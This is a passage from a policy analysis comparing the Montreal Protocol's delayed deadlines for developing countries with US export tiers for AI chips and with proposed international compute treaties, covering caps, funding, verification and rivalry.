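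The 2015 Paris Agreement moved away from the lists by having every country set its own target. This brought developing countries into the same system but did not give them the same obligation as rich countries or a date for reaching it.

A date alone would probably not have solved the problem. A few chemical companies made CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, steelworks and much else, and replacing them in the 1990s would have cost far more than the Fund paid to phase out CFCs.

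### Why the explanations cannot be ranked

The table compares the CFC deadlines with the patent and climate arrangements.

| Condition | Developing countries' CFCs | Russia's CFCs | Patents in the poorest countries | Climate convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable alternative | For most uses | For most uses | No close equivalent | For few uses in the 1990s |
| Others moved first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
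| Interim limits | Yes | Yes | No | None for developing countries |
| Date stood by default | Yes | Yes | No, extensions on request | No date |
| Payment linked to results | Yes | Not before the deadline | No | Not for meeting a national limit |
| Export markets closing | For some products | Unclear | No | No |
| Outcome | Nearly all met the 2010 date | Missed the 1996 date | Three extensions | No common obligation |

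The comparison strengthens the case that money, interim limits and dates that stand by default made the deadlines credible. Russia had interim limits and default dates but no early funding, while the poorest countries under TRIPS had none of the three. The comparison weakens the idea that developing countries follow once rich countries have gone first, because rich countries were already protecting patents when the poorest countries were given extra time.

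But four cases cannot separate six explanations, especially when several conditions change together. The patent and climate arrangements lacked both a firm date and a cheap alternative, so the absence of either could explain the result. Almost every developing country had access to the Fund, so there are few similar countries without it to compare them with. A better test would compare factories in the same country and industry that received grants at different times, and check whether those paid later also stopped using CFCs later.

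Even perfect data might not let us rank the conditions, because they may have worked only in combination. In the invented example at the start, the country complies when switching costs 7, the grant is 6 and missing the date costs 3. If a more expensive substitute raises the cost of switching to 10, the country misses the date. It also misses the date if the grant disappears, if it would lose no trade, or if it expects donors to make a second offer. Each condition is necessary in that example, so none can be called the main cause.

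## How do country tiers for AI chips compare with a grace period?

The United States has sorted countries into tiers for its export rules on AI chips, and countries in the same tier have the same degree of access. Tiers are a form of differentiation, like the Montreal Protocol's grace periods, but a grace period gives some countries extra freedom, whereas tiers restrict some countries to fewer chips than others.

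### Why the United States controls AI chips

Training the most advanced AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips running for months. US officials fear that such models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks or run mass surveillance. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to China. It extended the requirement to other countries a year later.

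Chips are easier to control than software because few companies can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps in the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of internationally controlled nuclear equipment. American export law also covers foreign products made with American technology, so BIS can control a chip that never passes through the United States.

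### The three tiers of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement worldwide, with different terms for three groups of countries.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for large orders |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Companies based there could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions |
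| Middle | All others, from Switzerland and Poland to India and Brazil | BIS would normally approve licences up to a national cap and refuse them above it |
| Third | Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | BIS would normally refuse licences |

The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a US measure of chips' computing power, in total from 2025 to 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Every middle-tier country had the same cap, which came to about one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta. The Protocol's ceiling on developing countries' CFC consumption, by contrast, was per person.

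BIS chose first-tier countries whose governments had measures to stop buyers from passing on advanced technology, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Wealth did not decide a country's tier. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were left out of the first tier, and Haiti and South Sudan, two of the world's poorest countries, were in the third tier because of arms embargoes.

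Buyers in the middle tier could get more chips in several ways. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 high-end chips, without a licence. If a government gave the United States suitable security assurances, BIS could as much as double the country's cap.

A company could also apply to become a "validated end user" by accepting strict security requirements. It then had its own limit in each country, which rose from about 40,000 high-end chips in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027 and did not count against the national cap. Validated companies from the first tier could also build data centres in the middle tier, but keep no more than 7 per cent of their total computing power in any one country there. A company with a million chips could have put up to 70,000 in Brazil.

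The framework limited who could own and host chips more than who could use AI. It placed no new restrictions on using advanced models over the internet, so a company in Poland could still have paid for access to a model running in Texas.

### A delay without an end date

The Bureau of Industry and Security set national caps for three years, through 2027, and planned to review them every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) presents the figures as a three-year roadmap that gives industry predictability. The bureau set no figures for later years, but the caps were not due to end in 2028, and the licensing policy would continue unless the bureau changed the regulations. A middle-tier government could plan up to 2027, but it had no date on which it would be able to buy as freely as Japan.

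The framework did include one kind of delay. BIS set validated companies' limits about twelve months behind the number of chips it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The limit came to roughly 100,000 high-end chips at the end of 2025 and 270,000 a year later. If BIS had estimated the lag correctly, leading developers would already have needed about 270,000 at the end of 2025.

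BIS argued that spreading the technology in stages would leave time to understand each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the largest clusters of chips appeared around the world. This is a reasonable case for a delay, but the delay doesn't lead to convergence. If a company is always a year behind leaders that keep building, the difference in the number of chips keeps growing. Developing countries could eventually meet the same CFC limit as rich countries because that limit stopped at zero.

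### Rescission, and the rules in force now

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. BIS told its officials not to enforce the framework and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS also issued guidance that day on stopping the diversion of chips.

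Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and export controls, reported that one official objection to the framework was that it harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Chip companies and allied governments had also protested. Nobody ever had to comply with the caps, so they show how a government might design tiers but not how countries would have responded.

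The formal rescission took another eighteen months. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed most of the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Exporters instead need a licence to send advanced chips to countries on three older US lists of security concerns, one of which includes China. They also need one to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS added because it saw a risk of diversion. Sales to qualifying American companies in those five countries are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

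The rule also covers remote access. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been able to rent them in foreign data centres. This was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the controls this way.

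Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 high-end chips, to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. For example, a supplier would need a licence if it knew that a data centre in Malaysia would rent 1,000 such chips to Chinese companies. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between two sites. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

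The national caps are gone, but the United States still gives countries different degrees of access. The five countries that BIS added in November are all Article 5 parties under the Montreal Protocol, which gives them extra time to comply. The chip rule places an extra requirement on their buyers, and BIS could add the countries without their agreement.

### Opposite directions

The 2025 framework makes the clearest comparison with Article 5 because BIS published its tiers and caps in full.

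| Question | Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol | US diffusion framework of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is favoured? | Developing countries | The United States and 18 partners |
| What is delayed? | Developing countries' duty to limit the chemicals | Other countries' access to large numbers of chips |
| What happens by default? | Each delay ends on a set date | The limits continue |
| Who decides a country's group? | The parties, in practice at the country's own request | The US government |
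| What do the less favoured countries receive? | Earlier deadlines, and a bill for the Multilateral Fund | A limited supply, with more in return for security commitments |
| What is the common end state? | The same limit, which for CFCs was zero | None stated, though the United States could eventually give every country the same access |

Article 5 gave poorer countries more freedom for a time before holding them to the same restrictions as everyone else, whereas a chip tier gives disfavoured countries less access than others and may eventually be replaced by equal access for all.

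This reversal changes who benefits from postponing the end date. Under the Protocol, developing countries might have wanted more time. If a chip tier had an end date, the disfavoured countries would want to keep to that date, and any pressure to postpone it would come from the government that wrote the rule. That government would have some reason to keep to the date, since its own chip companies lose sales while the limits last.

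Under UNEP's text of Article 5, developing countries are "entitled to delay" their compliance, whereas a middle-tier buyer under the framework had only a presumption that BIS would approve a licence.

The Protocol also needed convergence to protect the ozone layer, whereas convergence might work against one of BIS's aims. BIS wanted to prevent the diversion of chips and to keep the United States' lead in AI. A middle-tier country could help prevent diversion by improving its security, but it could do little to preserve the American lead, because more computing power abroad might itself narrow that lead.

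### Two designs with the same name

Someone who proposes a "grace period for compute" could mean either of two things.

In design A, exporting governments limit some countries' access to chips until set dates. The design resembles the 2025 framework with expiry dates added.

In design B, all countries accept the same duties on safety, reporting or security, and those with less capacity meet them later, with paid help. Belfield describes duties of this kind, under which companies would notify their government before the largest training runs, protect their models from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests.

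An invented country has 40 million people and 10,000 advanced chips. Its companies want 60,000 by 2029, but its government has no staff who can inspect a data centre. The dates and numbers below are also invented.

| From | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | It may own up to 20,000 chips | Rich countries must meet all the duties, while this country has none yet |
| 2031 | It may own up to 60,000 chips | It must register its chips and report large data centres |
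| 2034 | It may own as many chips as it likes | It must meet all the duties, including the full security standard |

Under design A, the country's companies can buy only 10,000 more chips before 2031, and have to wait two years longer than planned to buy the rest. The country receives no money. The limit ends in 2034 even if its data centres are not secure, because the date is the only condition.

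Under design B, the companies can buy all 60,000 chips in 2029. Suppose protecting their data centres to the common standard costs $50 million, and they would have spent $20 million on security anyway. An international fund pays the other $30 million, the incremental cost, and trains the government's inspectors. If the country has not registered its chips by 2031, the other members have three years to find out why before the full standard applies.

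Design B is closer to Article 5 because a country that starts behind has more freedom for a time, gets help with the extra cost, and ends with the same duties as everyone else. Design A has fixed dates, as Article 5 does, but the country has less freedom during the delay and takes on no new duties when it ends.

The Protocol limited rich countries' CFCs first. Design A does not do this for chips, although it can look more like the Protocol than design B does because it sets numerical limits on physical goods. To copy the Protocol's order, the United States and its partners would have to cap their own chips first and let poorer countries keep buying for some years. Such a treaty would be closer to the Protocol than design B is, but it would restrict computing power everywhere, which neither design does.

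### What a delay in security duties could cost

Design B also shares a weakness with Article 5, because some countries operate under looser rules for several years, and this could do more harm with AI. A factory that gives up CFCs a year late adds only that year's emissions. But someone who steals an advanced model's weights (its trained parameters) can copy them and send them anywhere at once, as BIS warned in the 2025 framework, and meeting the security standard the following year would not get them back.

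Negotiators could respond by delaying only some duties. The invented country might have until 2031 to report its data centres, but would have to meet the full security standard from the start at any site that stores the most advanced models. Negotiators could also cap a country's computing power while it uses the delay, much as Article 5 capped CFC consumption per person. Under a cap of 100,000 chips, the invented country would still qualify in 2029.

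Paying countries to meet security duties would go further than most security agreements. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons attract members by supporting peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry. That support is a benefit of membership, whereas the Multilateral Fund pays the costs of compliance.

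In design B, export controls could still serve the purpose of Article 4, which restricted trade with countries outside the Protocol. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. For design B, the agency would have to certify a country that was keeping to its delayed schedule, or the invented country would lose its supply before its duties began. A country could then be cut off only if it refused to join or fell behind. Middle-tier countries in 2025 could not have avoided limits by complying, because even the best security assurances would only have doubled their cap.

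## Which conditions for convergence hold for AI compute?

Design A would limit some countries' access to AI chips until set dates, and design B would give countries with less capacity more time to meet common duties on safety, reporting and security.

The table tests both against nine conditions that helped countries reach common limits on CFCs.

| Condition | CFCs | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
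| A harm that governments accept they share | A tonne did the same damage wherever it escaped | Fails | Partly holds |
| A substitute | Other refrigerants kept refrigerators cold | Partly holds | Partly holds |
| A stable unit | Tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone | Partly holds | Partly holds |
| Few suppliers | A few chemical companies | Holds for now | Holds for now |
| Trade leverage over outsiders | Strong over importers, weaker over producers | Partly holds | Holds for importers |
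| Affordable compensation | The Multilateral Fund paid the extra costs | Fails | Partly holds |
| Verification | National reports, checked against trade records and the air | Partly holds | Partly holds |
| An agreed end state | Zero | Fails | Partly holds |
| No military rivalry over the good | Refrigerants gave no army an edge | Fails | Fails |

### What AI authors take from the Protocol

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that one international institution should do all of the world's most advanced AI development and that everyone else should be banned from doing it. It cited the CFC phase-out as evidence that countries can unite to restrict a dangerous technology. It did not examine whether governments would accept the ban, so its case that the ban is possible rests largely on historical examples.

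The ozone example is less reassuring than they suggest, because HFCs, the "safer" replacement they describe for CFCs, warm the climate. In 2016 the parties had to agree to phase down HFCs too.

Other treaty drafts borrow more from weapons agreements. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, although its chip production quotas resemble the Protocol's limits on CFC production.

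Miotti's draft and MAGIC both leave out the part of the Protocol that matters most for convergence, the later deadlines for poorer countries. Miotti's draft gives every member the same duties. MAGIC would offer poorer members a share of the benefits of AI research instead of more time.

Agreeing that AI is dangerous may not be enough to produce a treaty of either kind. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that failures to coordinate can block collective action even when everyone agrees there is a problem. They list these failures, along with competition, accidents and corporate indifference, among the pressures that make AI's other risks worse.

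### Do governments share a harm?

Governments increasingly describe AI as a common danger. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Leaders called for stronger international safeguards at the General Assembly that September, according to People's Daily Online's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In 2024, Wasil and colleagues saw early signs that Chinese leaders acknowledged global security risks from advanced AI.

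But governments do not agree on what the harm is. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists AI systems that act on their own, military uses, engineered pandemics and unemployment among the risks that signatories might want to reduce. A government that worries mainly about jobs will want different rules from one that worries about pandemics. Ozone negotiators were dealing with a single harm that scientists could measure, whereas the worst harms on Finke's list have not happened.

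CFCs destroy ozone no matter who releases them, but the same chip can run a hospital's booking system or help someone plan a cyberattack. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes permits for compute but warns that "compute is not harm".

The condition partly holds for design B, because members can choose duties that address the harms they agree on. It fails for design A, because the United States limited chip exports partly to keep its lead in AI, and the countries held back have no reason to share that aim.

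### Is there a safer substitute?

A refrigerator with a new refrigerant kept food just as cold without damaging the ozone layer. The closest equivalent in AI would be a system that is as useful as today's models but safer. MAGIC's main task would be to develop one. Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that they had little evidence that such designs would work. They also admitted that less safe systems would win in a competitive market.

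More efficient algorithms let a developer train a model on fewer chips, but the model is just as capable and therefore just as dangerous, so these algorithms are not a safe substitute for compute.

Regulation can lead companies to develop or adopt a substitute. Hausenloy and colleagues point to unleaded petrol, which could not compete with leaded petrol at first but overtook it after governments restricted leaded fuel. DuPont likewise resumed its search for CFC substitutes once it expected regulation. But chemists could test whether a refrigerant contained chlorine or a fuel contained lead, while researchers have no comparable test for whether an advanced AI system is safe. A company therefore would not know when it had found a safe substitute.

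The two designs need less than this. Under design A, a country that cannot buy more chips can rent computing power abroad, so its companies can still train models, but they depend on a foreign supplier that could cut them off. Under design B, companies keep their chips and replace careless practices with secure ones. Locks, guards and reporting systems already exist, but reliable safety tests are harder to buy.

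### What would a limit count?

*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on international rules for reflecting sunlight with particles in the stratosphere, attributes much of the Protocol's success to its choice of what to measure. The parties set limits on the production and consumption of named chemicals rather than on something more contested, such as the thickness of the ozone layer.

Governments can measure compute too, but counting chips would mislead them. *Data Insights*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. The computing power of those shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. A country with a cap on its number of chips could therefore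 gain computing power by buying better ones.

The United States avoids this problem by counting processing performance. But the useful work a unit of performance can do also changes over time, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whichever year it is emitted. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

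The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model is high-impact if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that one critic calls this fixed threshold "structurally obsolete" because newer models reason well after far less training.

Design A can use processing performance as its unit, with these weaknesses. Design B needs such a unit only to decide which data centres are large enough to report. Sites either pass or fail Design B's security standard, so inspectors would have to judge whether each site meets it.

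### Ten years is 13 doublings

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, the computing power sold per quarter would double about 13.3 times during a ten-year delay, making it roughly 10,000 times as high. World HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year when the parties agreed on the Kigali Amendment. At that rate, it would have been only 2.6 to 4 times as high after ten years.

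Suppose a treaty lets a country buy a fixed amount of computing power each quarter, equal to 1 per cent of what the world buys now.

| Time since the treaty began | Doublings | World sales compared with now | The country's cap as a share of world sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2 | 4 times | 0.25% |
| 3 years | 4 | 16 times | 0.06% |
| 6 years | 8 | 256 times | 0.004% |
| 10 years | 13.3 | About 10,000 times | 0.0001% |

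Negotiators might intend a fixed cap to keep the country slightly behind, but within a few years it would shut the country out of the market. The country's developers would also learn to train better models with the same computing power. Each year, the cap would therefore hold back the economy more and do less for safety.

A long grace period can also let a country build up a great deal of computing power before it has to meet the standard. Suppose design B gives a country with 10,000 advanced chips ten years to secure its data centres, and its computing power grows as fast as world sales. Just before the deadline, it would have the equivalent of about 100 million of those chips. If the original chips were H100s, that would be more than 140 times the capacity of the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according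 to Epoch AI.

Growth at this pace may not last ten years. It has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold, and Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing, though not statistically significant ones. But even if sales doubled only every 18 months, they would rise about 100-fold in ten years.

### Indexed limits and shorter terms

Negotiators could let a cap rise with the market. A country might be allowed 1 per cent of the previous year's world sales. If sales grew 2.5-fold every year, the cap would stay at 0.4 per cent of current sales. Negotiators would need honest sales figures, which they could collect from a handful of chip companies.

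They could also fix the cap's growth rate in advance, which needs no sales data, but the rate could turn out to be wrong. If the cap rose 2.5-fold a year and sales growth then slowed to one doubling every 18 months, after three years the cap would be about four times as generous as they had intended.

Neither formula keeps the risk constant, because better algorithms make dangerous models possible with less computing power. That is why Hausenloy et al. and Miotti wanted limits on training to fall over time, starting from 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released two years later, took about 500 times as many.

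A single limit cannot both rise as chip sales grow and fall as algorithms improve, so negotiators would need separate rules for how much computing power a country may own and how large a model anyone may train.

Shorter delays would reduce the problem. In 18 months world chip sales would rise fourfold, about as much as HFC consumption might have risen in ten years. But a government with no inspectors may need more than 18 months to hire and train a team.

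A better rule for design B might end the delay on a fixed date or when the country passes a size threshold, whichever comes first. Egypt proposed a "red line" of this kind for CFCs in 1987. The invented country in the previous section had 10,000 chips, wanted 60,000 by 2029 and did not have to meet the full security standard until 2034. With a threshold of 50,000 chips, it would have to meet the standard in 2029. Some countries would stop just below the threshold, but they would have fewer chips to secure.

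### Few suppliers, for now

Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned around 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An international agency could locate most of the world's AI chips by asking a few companies.

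China is the main exception because it makes its own chips, though not yet on the same scale. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Ansari warns that this concentration may not last. In a pessimistic scenario, the spread of chipmaking and new ways to train models across many small sites would erode the suppliers' leverage by about 2032. In an optimistic scenario, their leverage would last until about 2036. A ten-year delay that began in 2027 would end in 2037, after both dates, and exporters might then be unable to enforce the duties it had postponed.

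### Leverage over countries that stay out

Countries that imported CFCs joined the Protocol partly to protect their supply. Most countries also import their advanced chips, so a similar threat to their supply, like the one in Belfield's proposed agreement, could bring them into design B. In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested making market access conditional on companies accepting the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

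The threat works less well on a country that can supply itself, as China and India could with CFCs. It can even backfire. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls push a rival to develop its own technology faster.

Design A also weakens the threat of exclusion, because it already withholds some of the chips a country wants. If the invented country may own only 20,000 chips, it can lose at most those 20,000 through exclusion, whereas under design B it could lose access to all 60,000 that its companies want.

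Members might also refuse to buy AI services from non-members, as the Protocol's members agreed to refuse refrigerators from non-members. But a buyer cannot tell from a model's answers which chips trained it, much as customs officers could not tell how a factory had cleaned a radio's circuit boards.

### What a fund could afford

The Multilateral Fund's entire $695 million budget for 2027 to 2029 would pay for 2 per cent of the New Carlisle data centre, which cost about $35 billion. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the industry spends $695 million roughly every six hours.

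A fund of this size could not compensate countries for the data centres they had to forgo under design A, or buy them a place among the leading AI developers.

Evaluation, reporting and security cost far less than data centres. There seems to be no published estimate of what they would cost worldwide, so the figures below are invented:

| Expense | Calculation | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
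| Inspectors, model tests and reporting in countries with large data centres | 20 countries × $10 million a year | $600 million |
| Small offices elsewhere | 100 countries × $1 million a year | $300 million |
| Extra security for data centres | 20 countries × $30 million, once | $600 million |
| Total | | $1.5 billion |

The total is a little over twice the Multilateral Fund's next budget, and about 4 per cent of the cost of New Carlisle. It is $500 million a year, or 0.05 per cent of $1 trillion. The security estimate could be much too low, because protecting a site from another government's hackers costs far more than protecting it from ordinary thieves. Even if security cost ten times the estimate, the total would be $6.9 billion, about a fifth of the cost of one large data centre.

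Governments could raise the money by auctioning permits for compute. The World Economic Forum suggests that the revenue could pay for audits and evaluations in countries that lack the capacity for them.

### The UN's proposed AI fund

A UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund in September 2024. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records that governments then asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to develop voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. In July 2025, Guterres presented options in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

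In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a Global AI Fund, which he described as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he promised to present recommendations soon. By then more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a network to share AI expertise (Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). The fund was still a proposal in late November, a month before he was due to leave office.

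At New Carlisle's cost of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, $3 billion would buy the equivalent of 60,000 H100s, which is the amount the companies in the invented country want for themselves. If governments spent the money on computing power for more than a hundred developing countries, each would get very little. The same sum would cover the invented three-year budget for evaluation, reporting and security twice.

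But Guterres wants the fund to help countries obtain skills, data and affordable computing power, and the UN has not designed it to pay for compliance. Contributions would also be explicitly voluntary, unlike those to the Multilateral Fund.

The 2025 options also divide countries by capacity, from tier 0, "AI nascent", to tier 4, "AI developers". A country moves up when its infrastructure, skills and data improve, but there is no deadline for doing so. The tiers could help decide which countries need money, but they would be a poor basis for a grace period, since a country that stayed in tier 0 would never have to take on the common duties.

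Basic administrative capacity is also scarce. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least-developed countries had no national AI strategy. Many governments would need help just to report their data centres.

### Could anyone check?

Scientists found illegal CFC-11 because it escaped into the air and reached monitoring stations in other countries. Chips give off no such gas, but large data centres use a lot of electricity and produce heat, which outsiders can sometimes detect. Epoch AI's public database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which makes it a useful but incomplete check on national reports.

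Seeing a building is also easier than knowing what its chips are doing. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI through hardware and found that the most mature methods work best inside one country. For example, cloud companies already keep billing records, and software can identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates. Researchers have not shown that the software is as accurate when an operator tries to hide the training.

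A treaty between rivals needs stronger evidence. Chips could record how much computation they perform, or produce cryptographic proof of how a company trained its model. Ansari finds that these tools still need research and estimates that they are six to eight years or more from wide use. If governments started work on them in 2027, the tools would be in wide use in 2033 at the earliest, a year after chip suppliers could lose their leverage in the pessimistic scenario.

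Supporters of verification reply that the devices can be breakable as long as they make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies, and leave traces that inspectors can find if a government tampers with its own chips. International nuclear inspectors already work on a similar principle.

Inspection can also work without new technology. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left for banned missiles. Inspectors could count chips at a data centre in a similar way. They would have more trouble stopping a trained model from leaving, because someone can copy it over a network cable.

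The Votkinsk inspections enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which was meant to last indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts. Good inspections helped keep the treaty working for years, but they could not make either government stay in it.

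Some verification proposals would also let an authority disable chips remotely. Ansari warns that this would concentrate power in the few countries that produce chips, above all the United States, and that importing countries would resist. At a summit in November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that buyers should have their own means of shutting AI down. She wanted her government to be able to cut off a foreign company's AI models in an emergency, as a condition of sale.

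Design A mainly requires governments to count chips and find those that traders have diverted. Design B can rely on registers and inspections in its early years. Neither design can yet give a suspicious rival good evidence of what another country's chips have computed.

### Where would the two groups meet?

For CFCs, the common end state was zero. Hardly anyone wants to reduce AI compute to zero, and governments have not agreed on another end state.

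Finke surveyed eight agreements on weapons and the environment, counting the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol as one. None specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Their termination provisions mainly covered what happens when a country wants to leave. A treaty without conditions for ending it suits a ban on CFCs, which nobody needs to lift, but is less well suited to limits on AI, which most supporters expect to relax once the technology is safe.

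Finke recommends a fixed term during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. In extraordinary circumstances, countries could withdraw before the term ends with four months' notice. The notice period matches the fastest known construction time for a leading AI data centre, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

Finke warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse on a known date could spend the final months preparing to expand. They might order chips and build data centres, much as Chinese producers built HFC plants before the baseline years.

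On paper, Design A ends with every country able to buy as many chips as it likes. But exporting governments would have to give up the advantage the limits protected, and none has promised to do so.

Design B has a more plausible meeting point, because rich and poor countries could follow the same security standard. But that standard would have to become stricter as models improved. A country with a ten-year delay might spend nine years preparing for rules that others had already replaced. Members could limit this problem by updating that country's final requirements on a published schedule and giving it extra money when the cost of meeting them rose.

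Guterres's proposed framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent evaluation and support for countries that need it. That resembles design B, but in November 2026 he was asking governments only to "begin discussions". He noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI before.

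### Can rivals accept the same rules?

Governments did not need refrigerants to compete militarily. In July 2026 Guterres warned that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026). In November he said that the capacity to weaponize AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies.

Probably the hardest objection to answer is that geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual constraints on military capabilities, as Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, argues. It expects that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great. Giving up CFCs did not make a country easier to attack, but a government that suspects its rival of cheating on military constraints has reason to cheat as well.

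Rivals have nevertheless agreed to limit nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible, according to the same study, once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

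The first example counts against design A, which would preserve one country's lead for years and require the others to trust that it would end. The second offers some hope for design B, but only if the United States and China both come to see unsafe AI as a danger to themselves. According to the study, the major powers are unlikely to reach a broad agreement before they share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

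Negotiators could try to avoid the problem by leaving military sites out of design B, but the same chips can do civilian and military work, so a government could keep inspectors out of a data centre by calling it military. Miotti's draft would close this loophole by covering both uses, but rivals would have to open their most sensitive sites to inspection.

Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, because it can show which policies are unlikely to transfer. Rivalry is less of an obstacle for many of the countries that would need extra time, because most of them do not compete with the United States or China to build the most advanced military AI. Delaying their reporting duties would not change the balance between those two powers, but it would become a security problem if either could place its own chips in such a country to escape inspection. Design B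 would therefore have to apply the full rules to foreign-owned data centres from the start.
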